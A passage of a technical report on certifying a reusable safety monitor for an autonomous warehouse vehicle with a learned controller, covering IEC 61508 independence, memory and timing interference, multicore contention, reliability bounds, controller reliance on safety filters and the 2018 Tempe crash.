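Annex F of IEC 61508-3 describes techniques for achieving independence between programs on a single computer. As Texas Instruments (2023) summarises it, programs must not interfere with each other's execution in a way that could cause a dangerous failure, and the developer has to demonstrate this for both memory and time. Independence in memory means one program can't change the data another uses. Independence in time means no program can make another fail by taking too much processor time or by holding on to something they both need, such as a communication port.

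The annex recommends analysing every possible cause of interference, in normal operation and after a fault. For the warehouse vehicle, the integrator would list the memory, peripherals and processor time that the monitor shares with other software, and the messages it exchanges with that software. The integrator would also consider how a failure could spread. For example, if the logging task divides by zero and the processor responds by halting, the monitor halts too.

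Annex F is only guidance, and IEC kept that status in its 2025 draft of the third edition, so integrators may use other techniques, but the requirement for independence is binding. Ladkin (2013), in *Separating critical software modules from non-critical software modules*, questioned how anyone can establish that the non-interference analysis the standard requires is a good one. If the integrator forgets a shared resource, an assessor may not notice that it is missing from the analysis.

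The monitor's protection has to work whatever the other software does, because testing that software against its own specification doesn't rule out interference. A mailing-list contributor in *systemsafety Digest, Vol 55, Issue 11* observed that a program can meet its functional specification while taking too many processor cycles, holding a shared resource or using another program's storage. The same contributor thought it generally impractical to assess everything a program might do. It is especially impractical for a learned controller, which may behave differently after each retraining.

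### What the read-only kernel needs from the application

The copy of SAFERTOS in the LM3S9B96's ROM is a useful test of how much protection fixed code provides. No program can overwrite it, but the kernel still depends on the application in several ways.

The kernel keeps its changing data in 524 bytes of ordinary working memory. If the logging task writes past the end of an array and into this area, the kernel may lose track of the time or of which task should run next. It can detect some of this damage. According to Texas Instruments, the kernel calls an error routine when it finds corrupted scheduling data or when a task is about to run out of stack, the memory that holds the task's temporary values. But the application's developer has to write that routine and make it put the machine into a safe state. The routine runs with interrupts disabled and must never return. An endless loop that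 did nothing would meet both conditions, but it could leave the vehicle's motor running on its last command.

The monitor's own data has even less protection. Its speed limit and latest distance reading are in the application's part of memory, and the kernel cannot check whether their values are correct.

The application also fills in the interrupt table that the processor uses to reach the kernel. A wrong address there would probably stop the kernel from working at all, so the developer would notice it in the first test. A wrong clock rate is easier to miss. The application gives the kernel the processor's frequency and the number of timer ticks per second, and the kernel divides the first number by the second to set its timer. In the manual's example, the frequency is 50 MHz and there are 1,000 ticks per second, so each tick lasts 50,000 clock cycles. If the application has actually set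 the processor to 25 MHz, each tick takes 2 milliseconds instead of 1. A monitor that should check for obstacles every 0.1 seconds then checks every 0.2 seconds, and at 1.5 m/s the vehicle may travel another 0.15 m before the monitor reacts.

Other tasks can also delay the monitor, even if it has the highest priority. Any task can mask interrupts, which stops the kernel from switching tasks until interrupts are enabled again. A task can also suspend the scheduler, the part of the kernel that chooses which task runs. A task that has the monitor's handle, the reference the kernel gives out when it creates a task, can suspend the monitor, and the suspension has no time-out. The manual tells developers to mask interrupts only briefly, but lets them decide how long is acceptable.

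Suppose the logging task suspends the scheduler for 200 milliseconds while it saves a file. At 1.5 m/s, the vehicle travels 0.30 m in that time. The stopping zone of 1.05 m calculated earlier allowed a total response time of 0.2 seconds. The response can now take 0.4 seconds, so the vehicle needs

1.5 × 0.4 + 1.5²/(2 × 1.5) = 0.60 + 0.75 = 1.35 m

If the zone is still 1.05 m, the vehicle has 0.45 m left when its brakes act, and it hits the obstacle at about 0.95 m/s. Nothing has corrupted the kernel or the monitor, and the logging task has used only functions the manual permits.

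The integrator could instead run the distance check in a high-priority interrupt routine, at a priority from 0 to 4. The kernel never delays these interrupts, even while it masks others. But such a routine can't call the kernel, so the monitor would lose the services for which the integrator chose SAFERTOS. Code with full access to the processor could also mask these interrupts directly.

### What a memory protection unit fixes

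A memory protection unit is hardware that checks each of the processor's memory accesses against a table of permitted regions. The manual for the ROM copy of SAFERTOS lists no functions for controlling one. Later versions of the kernel can give each task its own regions (WITTENSTEIN high integrity systems, *Coping with Complexity, Designing for Safety*, 2020). The kernel's code and data are in regions that only privileged code can access, and the kernel reprograms the other regions every time it switches tasks. If the logging task tries to write to the monitor's speed limit, the hardware blocks the write and starts a fault routine.

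The supplier claims only "a degree of spatial separation" for this feature. That caution is justified because developers have to define the memory regions correctly, and security researchers have found flaws in FreeRTOS's memory protection. Those flaws are a reason to ask for evidence about the software that controls the hardware.

The integrator must also decide what the fault routine does. If it restarts the chip and the restart takes half a second, a vehicle moving at 1.5 m/s travels 0.75 m without a monitor, unless its brakes engage automatically. Stopping only the faulty task keeps the monitor running, but the integrator must then show that the monitor does not depend on that task.

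A memory protection unit checks only its own processor's memory accesses. Many devices can write to memory without going through the processor, using direct memory access (DMA). For example, a camera's driver supplies a memory address, and the hardware copies the image there. If the driver supplies the wrong address, the image may overwrite the monitor's data. Graphics processors and other accelerators that run neural networks also read their inputs and write their results this way.

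Larger chips have a second kind of protection unit, an IOMMU, which checks memory accesses by devices. ELISA's *Functional safety with Xen, Zephyr and Linux for avionics, automotive and industrial* (2026) describes how Xen, a hypervisor (software that runs several operating systems on one chip), can use this hardware. Xen divides the processor cores, memory and devices among the operating systems and prevents each from reaching the others' shares. An integrator could run the learned controller under Linux in one share and the monitor in another. Xen and its settings would then be part of the safety argument.

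Linux alone would be a weaker barrier. ELISA's *Interference Scenarios for an ARM64 Linux System* describes ways components can interfere with each other inside the Linux kernel, even when they have the same integrity level.

### Detecting a late monitor

Memory protection doesn't guarantee the monitor any processor time. Annex F suggests techniques for this, including fixed time slots, strict priorities and limits that stop a task when it runs too long. Fixed slots are the easiest to analyse because each task gets its slot whatever the other tasks do, but they waste processor time when a task doesn't need its slot.

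WITTENSTEIN high integrity systems' *Checkpoints and Temporal Separation* (2017) describes a cheaper alternative that uses timers. In its example, a task should reach each checkpoint 45 to 55 time units after the previous one. If the task arrives early or late, an error routine runs. The supplier acknowledges that this method detects a delay but does not prevent it. The method also depends on the timer interrupt, so a task that masks interrupts can disable both the monitor and the check on it.

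A hardware watchdog with its own clock avoids that weakness. It is a timer that stops the vehicle unless the monitor restarts it regularly. Suppose the monitor restarts it in every 0.1-second cycle and it expires after 0.12 seconds. The 200-millisecond suspension would then add at most 0.02 seconds to the response time, or 0.03 m of travel at 1.5 m/s. The logging task could still cause unnecessary stops, but it could no longer cause a collision by delaying the monitor.

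The monitor must restart the watchdog itself, and only after finishing its check. If a separate timer routine restarted the watchdog, the watchdog would keep running normally after the monitor had stopped.

### Protecting the data that programs exchange

Even with its own memory and enough time to run, the monitor can still act on bad data. The 61508 Association expects developers to consider messages that are lost, repeated, out of order, corrupted or late, and whether the receiver could mistake an ordinary message for a safety message.

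One solution is to treat the network as untrustworthy and put all the checks at its two ends. The term for this in IEC 61508 is a black channel, as Larrucea Ortube explains in a doctoral dissertation on mixed-integrity systems. In the warehouse vehicle, a certified distance sensor could add a sequence number, its identity and a checksum to each reading. The network software would not need a certificate, because the monitor would check all three when the message arrived.

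The monitor uses the sequence number to detect a lost or repeated reading, and the identity to detect one from the wrong sender. A good 32-bit checksum misses only about one random corruption in 4.3 billion. The monitor also needs a limit on how long it waits for a valid reading. If the sensor sends a reading every 50 milliseconds, the monitor might brake after 100 milliseconds without a valid one. The vehicle can travel 0.15 m in that time, so the integrator has to add this distance to the stopping zone.

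None of these checks can show that the sensor's reading was right. If the learned controller estimated the distance from camera images and sent the monitor a wrong value, the checksum would still match. Annex F advises against passing data from a less trusted program to a more trusted one unless the receiver can verify it. The monitor should therefore have its own certified source for distance and speed. It can still receive the learned controller's commands, because its job is to check them.

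The learned controller can also interfere with the monitor by sending too many messages, which Electronic Design's *Protect Software Components From Interference In ISO 26262 Systems* calls "babbling". If the monitor's command to brake travels over the same network, it may have to wait behind thousands of other messages. The integrator can limit each sender's rate or give the brake its own wire.

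### Contention on multicore chips

Many learned controllers need far more computing power than a microcontroller like the LM3S9B96 offers. They run on chips with several processor cores and often an accelerator. The integrator could reserve one core for the monitor so that other tasks don't take its processor time, but the cores usually share the route to memory.

When a core needs a value, it first checks its own cache, a small, fast memory. If the value isn't there, it checks a larger cache shared with the other cores, and then main memory. A neural network reads large amounts of data, which can push the monitor's data out of the shared cache. The monitor then has to fetch its data from main memory again, and its requests wait behind the network's on the bus and at the memory controller. As a result, the monitor takes longer to carry out the same instructions.

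Bechtel and Yun (2019), in *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore*, ran a test program on its own core of a common embedded chip while attacking programs ran on the other cores. The test program took more than 300 times as long as it did when running alone. Dividing the shared cache among the cores did not prevent this, because the programs still competed for the cache's internal hardware. If a monitor's obstacle check normally took 1 millisecond, the same slowdown would extend it to 0.3 seconds, during which the vehicle would travel 0.45 m.

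Bechtel and Yun wrote their attacking programs to cause as much delay as possible, and the test program used memory heavily. An ordinary neural network would probably slow a small monitor much less. But the result shows that a separate core doesn't guarantee independence in time, and that an integrator can't assume a safe limit without analysing the chip.

If retraining also makes the network larger, it may use more memory bandwidth and slow the monitor, even if the monitor's code hasn't changed. *Tight Cache Contention Analysis for WCET Estimation on Multicore Systems* (2025) calculates how much cache contention adds to a program's longest running time, with separate results for each competing task. If the integrator's evidence depends on a particular competing task, it may no longer apply when the learned controller changes.

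A limit on delay that holds for any competing workload would be more useful. *A Per-Access Upper Bound for Shared-Resource Interference in Direct-Mapped Multicore Architectures* (2026) derives one for a fixed hardware configuration and a fixed rule for sharing access, and shows that a worst-case workload can reach it. For example, if the monitor makes 20,000 memory accesses per cycle and other cores can delay each one by at most 200 nanoseconds, the total delay is at most 4 milliseconds, whatever the neural network does. The vehicle travels 6 millimetres in that time.

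The proof applies only if someone has separately shown that the real chip meets its assumptions. This may be difficult, because commercial multicore chips have complex designs built for high performance. Larrucea Ortube notes that such designs conflict with safety engineering's usual preference for simple, predictable devices. They also make the longest running time harder to calculate, which increases the cost of certification.

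### The aviation guidance

Aircraft manufacturers have the same problem. The FAA addresses it in Advisory Circular 20-193, *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), which describes an acceptable way to get approval for a multicore computer. The circular builds on CAST-32A, an earlier paper by certification authorities.

The applicant first identifies the chip's interference channels, the shared features through which one program could affect another. These include caches, memory controllers and buses, and sometimes features the chip's documentation barely describes. The applicant then limits the interference and verifies that the limits work. The applicant also has to show that the programs' combined demands don't exceed what the chip can supply.

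The amount of testing depends on whether the computer has robust partitioning, meaning that it keeps programs from interfering with each other's memory and timing even though they share hardware. If it does, the applicant can test each program and measure its longest running time separately. If it doesn't, the applicant has to test with all the programs running together in their final configuration.

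AC 20-193 doesn't apply to warehouse vehicles, but this distinction is relevant to premise 3. With robust partitioning, timing evidence for the monitor can remain valid after the integrator installs a new learned controller. Without robust partitioning, each new controller creates a new final configuration, and the integrator has to repeat at least some of the tests.

### What the seL4 proofs guarantee

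Proof gives stronger evidence of independence in memory than testing does. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) gave a computer-checked proof that a small operating system kernel does what its specification requires. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof covered every input and every sequence of calls. Researchers later extended the proof to the compiled machine code on some processors. They also proved that the kernel enforces access rights, so a program can't change memory it has no right to change.

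This suits a monitor that shares a processor with changing software, because the proof applies to any program, including a learned controller that nobody has trained yet. A test shows only that the programs tested didn't overwrite the monitor's data.

The proof depends on assumptions, like those in a safety manual. The hardware must behave as modeled, and the kernel's start-up code and its few hundred lines of assembly code must be correct. Devices must not use DMA to write to memory they have no right to change. The integrator must also assign access rights correctly, because the kernel enforces the rights it is given even if they are wrong.

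The original seL4 proofs cover a kernel on a single core and do not establish how long its operations take. A later version of seL4 can limit each program's processor time, but limits on one core don't stop another core from using up the memory bandwidth. An integrator who runs seL4 on a multicore chip therefore still has to do the timing analysis.

### Three ways to arrange the hardware

The warehouse vehicle's integrator could run the monitor and the learned controller on one processor, give the monitor a separate safety core on the same chip, or put the monitor on its own chip. Each arrangement requires different evidence.

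| | One processor with memory protection | Safety core on the same chip | Separate chip with the final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Correct regions for every task, and control of DMA | No way for the main cores or their devices to write to the safety core's memory or settings | No route from the main chip to the monitor's memory, including through software updates |
| Time | The longest delay that any task can cause | A limit on delays from shared memory and buses, or a monitor that uses neither | The monitor's own running time |
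| Data | Checks on data from other tasks | Checks on data from other cores | Checks on messages between the chips |
| Shared failures | Processor, kernel, power, clock and reset | Power, clock, reset and often start-up software | Any power supply or reset signal that the chips share |
| After retraining | New timing evidence, unless the design enforces limits | New timing evidence if the cores share memory | No new evidence on interference if the connections stay the same |

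Running the monitor and the uncertified software on one processor is the cheapest option, and it may be enough for a small learned controller. But it requires the most evidence about software, because the monitor depends on the kernel and the settings of the memory protection unit. WITTENSTEIN high integrity systems points out that a single core doesn't separate tasks in time by itself, so software has to do it.

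A safety core does not always provide the same separation in time as a separate processor. The supplier considers the two "identical" for this purpose because the cores are physically distinct, but its diagram shows the cores sharing working memory, flash memory and peripherals, which is where contention occurs. The claim would be reasonable for a safety core that runs the whole monitor from its own memory. This is often possible, because a stopping-distance rule needs very little memory.

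Putting the monitor on a separate chip eliminates contention for memory. Electronic Design calls separate hardware the most thorough method, but notes that the communication link could still cause interference. The second chip also adds cost and makes the circuit more complex.

The separate chip must also be able to override the learned controller's commands to the motor and brakes. If both chips can send commands to the motor, the learned controller could send one to accelerate just after the monitor has sent one to stop. A better design lets the motor run only while the monitor's chip supplies an enabling signal on its own wire. The learned controller can still set the speed while the signal is on, but it can't restore the signal after the monitor removes it. Similarly, a spring can apply the brake whenever the monitor cuts the electric current that holds it off.

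Many mobile robots already keep the scanner and safety controller separate from the navigation computer. Process plants have moved towards integration. The 61508 Association (2023) describes a range of designs for a plant's control and safety systems, from complete physical separation, which it calls a "legacy concept", to a common system for both. Plant operators evidently see advantages in integration, but their ordinary control software doesn't usually change its behaviour through retraining.

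A separate chip makes premise 3 much easier to satisfy for a supplier who wants to sell one monitor to many integrators. The supplier can keep the hardware as well as the code the same for every integrator, and measure the monitor's timing once. On a shared chip, premise 3 depends on facts about the other software and the hardware that only the integrator can establish.

### Shared power, clock and reset

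Even two chips can fail together if they depend on the same parts. Microchip's *System Design Approach* describes a design in which a second subsystem forces the machine into a safe state when it detects that the first has failed. The design depends on the two not failing from a common cause, and the integrator has to ensure this.

A complete loss of power is usually harmless in the warehouse vehicle, because the enabling signal disappears and the spring applies the brake. A voltage slightly too high or too low is more dangerous, because it could make both chips calculate wrongly or damage the output that switches the motor off. A shared voltage regulator that disabled the safety function once in ten million hours would use up the entire SIL 3 allowance. The integrator can fit a separate circuit that measures the supply voltage and removes the enabling signal when the voltage leaves the permitted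 range.

The watchdog needs its own clock. If it shares one with the monitor and that clock slows to half its normal rate, the monitor runs half as often, but the watchdog also waits twice as long and doesn't detect the slowdown.

If the main chip can reset the monitor's chip, a fault that repeatedly restarts the main chip may keep the monitor from running. The motor and brake outputs should therefore go to their safe state during a reset and stay there until the monitor has completed its own checks. On chips with a safety core, software on the main cores sometimes loads the safety core's program at start-up. The integrator then has to prevent that software from loading the wrong program or from restarting the safety core while the vehicle is moving.

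The update system could also connect the learned controller to the monitor. An integrator who retrains the controller every month will probably send new versions over a network. If the same system can rewrite the monitor's flash memory, a faulty update could overwrite the monitor or change its stopping distance. Storing the monitor's code in ROM would protect it, but the configuration data would still need a separate lock, such as a switch that a technician has to operate on the vehicle.

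## How much risk remains when the monitor works

The fourth premise of the argument for transfer is that if the monitor works, risk stays within its target whatever the controller does. Even if the warehouse vehicle's integrator has put the monitor on its own chip with its own sensors, so that no other software can disturb it, the vehicle can still hit someone in two ways. The learned controller may do something dangerous that the monitor's rule does not cover, or the rule may cover it and the monitor may fail to act. How often either happens depends on the controller as well as the monitor.

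### The rate of uncontrolled hazards

Let λ be the number of dangerous commands the learned controller gives per hour, meaning commands that would lead to a collision if nothing intervened. Let c be the coverage, the share of these commands that the monitor's rule would catch if the monitor worked perfectly. Let p be the probability that the monitor fails when it has to act.

Of the λ dangerous commands per hour, λ(1 − c) fall outside the rule. The other λc fall within it, and the monitor fails on a fraction p of them. Uncontrolled hazards therefore occur at a rate of

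λ[(1 − c) + c·p]

Suppose the controller gives one dangerous command every 100 hours, the rule covers 99.9% of them, and the monitor fails once in 10,000 demands. The rate is then

0.01 × [0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001] ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

or one uncontrolled hazard in about 91,000 hours. If the risk assessment calls for SIL 3, the limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 110 times lower.

| Dangerous commands per hour (λ) | Coverage (c) | Monitor's failure probability (p) | Uncontrolled hazards per hour |
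|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.01 | 0.9999 | 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.01 | 0.9999 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.00009 | 0.999 | 10⁻⁴ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁸ |

A tenfold improvement in p lowers the total risk by only 8%, because most of the risk comes from the gap in coverage. Even a monitor that never failed would leave a risk of 10⁻⁵ per hour. A supplier who moves from a SIL 3 to a SIL 4 development process improves p, but the integrator may gain almost nothing.

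Reaching 10⁻⁷ with this controller would require the rule and the monitor together to miss no more than one dangerous command in 100,000. Keeping the original monitor would instead require a better controller, with λ below about 9 × 10⁻⁵, or one dangerous command in 11,000 hours.

### More frequent demands on an unchanged monitor

Suppose the first version of the controller meets this condition, with λ = 5 × 10⁻⁵. The rate of uncontrolled hazards is 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, about half the SIL 3 limit. The integrator then retrains the controller to finish its routes faster, and λ rises to 2 × 10⁻⁴. The rate becomes 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, more than twice the limit, although the monitor is unchanged.

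Premise 4 allows the controller to do anything, so λ could be far higher. A controller that gave a dangerous command every minute would cause an uncontrolled hazard about every 15 hours. The premise is false unless the integrator also shows a limit on λ. The monitor's log helps, since at high coverage the number of justified interventions is close to the number of dangerous commands. But the log leaves out commands the rule does not cover.

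More frequent demands can also change the monitor's classification under IEC 61508. If the vehicle runs continuously, the first controller needs the monitor 0.4 times a year, which is low-demand mode, while the retrained one needs it 1.8 times a year, which is high-demand mode.

*Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) models a function needed at most once a year, in which some dangerous failures stay hidden until a periodic test or a real demand reveals them. Suppose the monitor's brake output fails in this way at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and a technician tests it once a year. A failure then stays hidden for half a year on average, so the chance of finding the output broken at a random moment is

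2 × 10⁻⁷ × 4,380 hours ≈ 8.8 × 10⁻⁴

This probability of failure on demand is in the SIL 3 band for low-demand mode. The change of controller puts the same output in high-demand mode, where the measure is the failure rate itself, and 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour is only in the SIL 2 band.

The two modes need different measures because a yearly test is useful only if it usually comes before the next demand. At λ = 0.01 there are about 88 demands a year, so the next demand comes about four days after a failure, and the test is almost always too late. The accident rate from hidden hardware failures then levels off at the hardware's failure rate, so a fixed p would overstate it. The accident rate from design faults has no such ceiling, because those faults are present from the start.

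### Coverage depends on the controller

By this formula, a monitor seems to make the testing feasible. Showing SIL 3 by testing alone would take 30 million failure-free hours. With the monitor in place, the integrator only has to show that λ is below 9 × 10⁻⁵, which takes about 33,000 hours without a dangerous command for 95% confidence. Forty vehicles running around the clock could finish in five weeks.

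But the integrator also has to show that coverage is 99.9%. By the same statistical rule, the monitor would have to catch about 3,000 dangerous commands without missing any. A controller that gives one every 11,000 hours would take 33 million hours to produce that many, so the saving disappears. Developers could collect dangerous commands much faster from an earlier, worse version of the controller, but the result would carry over only if coverage stays the same as the controller improves.

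Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested that assumption. They trained a neural network to drive in a simulated town and saved five versions during training. Each version attempted 2,400 trips without a monitor. The researchers then replayed the trips with a monitor that used no machine learning. It measured distances by laser and could brake in the last two seconds before a crash. They counted a crash as covered only if the monitor prevented it, so their figure accounts for the monitor's own failures.

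In normal traffic without the monitor, the second version crashed 0.50 times per kilometre and the fifth 0.29 times. The monitor prevented 76% of the second version's crashes but only 57% of the fifth's. With the monitor on, the fifth version therefore crashed slightly more often than the second, 0.125 times per kilometre against 0.120. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second when neither had the monitor, but 18% more often when both did.

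Further training had removed many of the crashes that the monitor was good at preventing, and a larger share of the remaining crashes were hard for it to prevent. Across all traffic levels, applying the second version's coverage to the fifth would have underestimated the fifth's crash rate by 39%.

The car in Terrosi and colleagues' study crashed every few kilometres, so it was nothing like a finished product, and they offer their figures only as proof that the effect can occur. That is enough to show that c can't be treated as a constant of the monitor. An integrator who has measured λ and c on different versions of the controller therefore can't simply put both into the formula.

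### A complex channel and a possibly perfect one

The monitor's own failure probability, p, has a similar weakness. A monitor with a design fault fails only on some demands, and a new controller may produce more of those demands. Work on nuclear power stations suggests a way to avoid this problem.

The Sizewell B reactor in England has two protection systems, either of which can shut it down. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible that this code was faultless, so the requirement was at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out how to combine a complex channel, A, with a simple one, B, that may have no faults.

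If both channels were complex and each failed once in 1,000 demands, assessors could not multiply the two figures and claim that both would fail together only once in a million demands. Some demands are harder than others, so when one channel fails, the demand is more likely to be a hard one and the other channel is more likely to fail too. The probability that both fail is the product plus a covariance, which engineers rarely know.

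Littlewood and Rushby instead use the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. If B is perfect, the pair cannot fail. If B is imperfect, they assume the worst, that it fails every time A does. The pair then fails only when A fails and B is imperfect. B either has a fault or does not, whatever demand arrives, so a failure of A on one demand gives no information about it. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

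P(both channels fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

where p_A is the probability that A fails on a random demand and p_B is the probability that B is imperfect.

In practice, assessors know neither number exactly, and their doubts about the two may be linked. If A fails in testing, they may suspect that its developers misunderstood a requirement that B shares. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for such common causes to the product p_A × p_B. They suggest plausible values of C = 10⁻⁵, p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², which give a total of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Lowering both p_A and p_B to 10⁻⁴ would reduce the product to 10⁻⁸, but C would keep the total at about 10⁻⁵.

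For a monitor, they replace p_A with the rate at which the operating channel fails dangerously, because that channel works all the time. The rate of undetected failures is then at most

M₁ + F_A × P_B

where F_A is the operating channel's failure rate, P_B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting failures, and M₁ is the rate of failures due to anything the two share, such as a sensor.

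A monitor can also intervene when it shouldn't. The rate of unneeded interventions is at most M₂ + F₂ × P₂, where F₂ is how often an imperfect monitor would intervene without need, P₂ is the probability that it is imperfect in this way, and M₂ again covers shared parts. If k₁ is the cost of an undetected failure and k₂ the cost of an unneeded intervention, the total risk per hour is at most

k₁(M₁ + F_A·P_B) + k₂(M₂ + F₂·P₂)

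A supplier can reduce the first part with a modest claim, such as P_B = 10⁻³. The second part is a risk that the monitor adds. Where an unneeded intervention is dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that P₂ may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶, unless testing shows that F₂ is small.

A monitor can meet its specification and still create a hazard, as happened on American Airlines Flight 903 in May 1997. While the pilots were trying to recover from a series of stalls, the aircraft rolled at more than 40 degrees per second. The monitor's designers had considered such rates implausible, so it treated the accurate readings as a sign of a failed data connection and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' instrument displays for a while.

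### What this adds to certifying once

A probability of perfection suits a reusable monitor because it does not depend on the controller. A perfect monitor works on every demand within its specification, including those from a controller that nobody has trained yet. The bound assumes that an imperfect monitor fails every time, so a new controller can't worsen the bound by triggering the monitor's weak points. A supplier could estimate P_B once and give the estimate to every integrator.

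The result also clarifies what a certificate for systematic capability means. Littlewood and Rushby argue that traditional software assurance is best understood as evidence that the software may be perfect. They note that aircraft guidelines already allow a system that needs level A assurance, the highest level, to combine a level A monitor with a level C operating channel.

P_B can replace p in the formula for the warehouse vehicle, but it can't replace the gap in coverage. Littlewood and Rushby exclude that gap from their idea of perfection because how well a measurable rule matches real danger varies from one demand to the next. With P_B = 10⁻³, the original controller would have an uncontrolled hazard rate of up to 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, plus M₁. The integrator still has to supply λ, c and M₁, and λ and c can change whenever the controller changes.

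### Objections to a probability of perfection

Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that nobody has experience of estimating such probabilities. They consider values of 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible for a simple, thoroughly verified channel, but there is no agreed method for deriving such a value from an SC 3 certificate.

The meaning of the number is also unclear, because a supplier writes one monitor, which either has a fault or does not. Littlewood and Rushby suggest imagining all the programs that the same development process might have produced and taking the share that are imperfect. Engineers can't observe those other programs, so the estimate depends on judgement.

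Proof does not remove the need for judgement, because the specification may be wrong. A single failure, in testing or in service, shows that the channel is imperfect, so if a monitor failed in one customer's vehicle, its supplier could no longer claim perfection to any customer. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later relaxed the requirement to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which fails so rarely that the difference from perfection hardly matters in practice.

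Reuse also makes the number harder to interpret. If 100 integrators buy a monitor with P_B = 10⁻³, there is a 99.9% chance that no copy has a design fault and a 0.1% chance that every copy does, because the copies are identical. The number does not mean that one vehicle in 1,000 has a faulty monitor. The average risk per vehicle is the same as if each integrator had developed its own monitor to the same standard, but the accidents would be concentrated in the cases where the shared monitor was faulty.

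### Controllers that come to rely on a monitor

Developers often train a controller with the monitor already switched on, which prevents crashes during training and usually speeds up learning. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, warn that a controller trained this way may come to depend on the monitor. In one common method, the controller proposes a command, the monitor corrects it, and the machine carries out the corrected version. The training algorithm then credits the resulting reward to the original command, so a dangerous command can earn as much as a safe one.

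*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in a simple simulated task where a robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The team trained the robot in four ways, with or without a control barrier function filter and with or without a penalty for unsafe commands, then tested each version in 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Success with the filter on | Success without the filter |
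|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

Without the filter, the robot that had trained behind it did worse than one trained without any protection. With the filter on, it scored 98.8%, almost as high as the 99.0% for the robot trained with the penalty. An integrator who tested only the complete system might not notice that the first robot's controller depended on the monitor far more than the second's.

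Penalties do not always solve the problem. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents learned a snake game, some with a shield that blocked dangerous moves and deducted 100 points for each. After training, all the agents performed similarly with the shield on, but over 1,000 games without it, the agent trained unshielded did better than all the others. One possible reason, according to the paper, is that the shield penalised moves that might lead to a crash, while the unshielded agent learned from actual crashes.

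Some evidence points the other way. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), agents kept much of their advantage after the researchers removed the shield, especially when they phased it out gradually. Gradual removal also led to considerably fewer safety violations than training without a shield, though it did not prevent them all. Reliance on the shield therefore results from how developers train a controller, and they can reduce it.

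Developers may have little reason to lower λ, the rate at which the monitor has to intervene, if they judge a controller only by how well it does its job. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a controller trained behind an ideal filter, with no information about it, can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety limits in mind. Nothing in such training lowers λ. In one test in *Learning When to Act* (2026), a controller for a pendulum could choose its commands but not how long to wait between them, and the monitor intervened in 80.6% of control steps. At that rate, the warehouse monitor, which checks ten times per second, would intervene about 29,000 times an hour. The monitor and fallback would control the vehicle most of the time, and it would be safe only while they worked.

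Reliance also means that assessors can't multiply separate estimates of λ and P_B as if they were unrelated. If a fault in the monitor lets the vehicle take one kind of dangerous shortcut, a controller trained for speed behind that monitor may discover the shortcut and use it often. The controller would then be most dangerous when the monitor is faulty.

A supplier's improvements to the monitor can also cause problems. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes training robots to cooperate with a safety filter and calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment. If a supplier corrects a monitor or an integrator changes its limits, a controller trained with the old version may trigger many more interventions.

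### Unneeded interventions

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures for a monitor: the safety it adds, the hazard that remains, and its "availability cost", which is how much it reduces the system's performance. The formula for uncontrolled hazards leaves out availability cost. Suppose a collision costs 10,000 times as much as an unneeded stop. At 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ collisions per hour, the warehouse's managers might never see one. An unneeded stop every ten hours, which they would see daily, would cost the warehouse about as much as all the collisions.

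They would then have a reason to switch the monitor off sometimes, for instance in a crowded loading bay. If it is off for 1% of the vehicle's operating time, or about 15 minutes a day, and dangerous commands are equally likely at any time, the rate of uncontrolled hazards rises from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. This increase cancels the benefit of the supplier's work to reduce p from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The rate would rise further if the monitor were off in a crowded loading bay, since dangerous commands are more likely there.

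Designers can also weaken a monitor before anyone uses it. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in February 2005 because the tanks feeding them were empty. Other tanks held plenty of fuel, but the computer that controlled fuel transfer could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could warn when they were low, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam.

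### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, had a factory-fitted emergency braking system that switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving.

According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, Uber's software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded its record of her movements each time it reclassified her. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

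The software then delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. After the delay, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown instead of braking hard, because its designers allowed emergency braking only if it could avoid a collision completely. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

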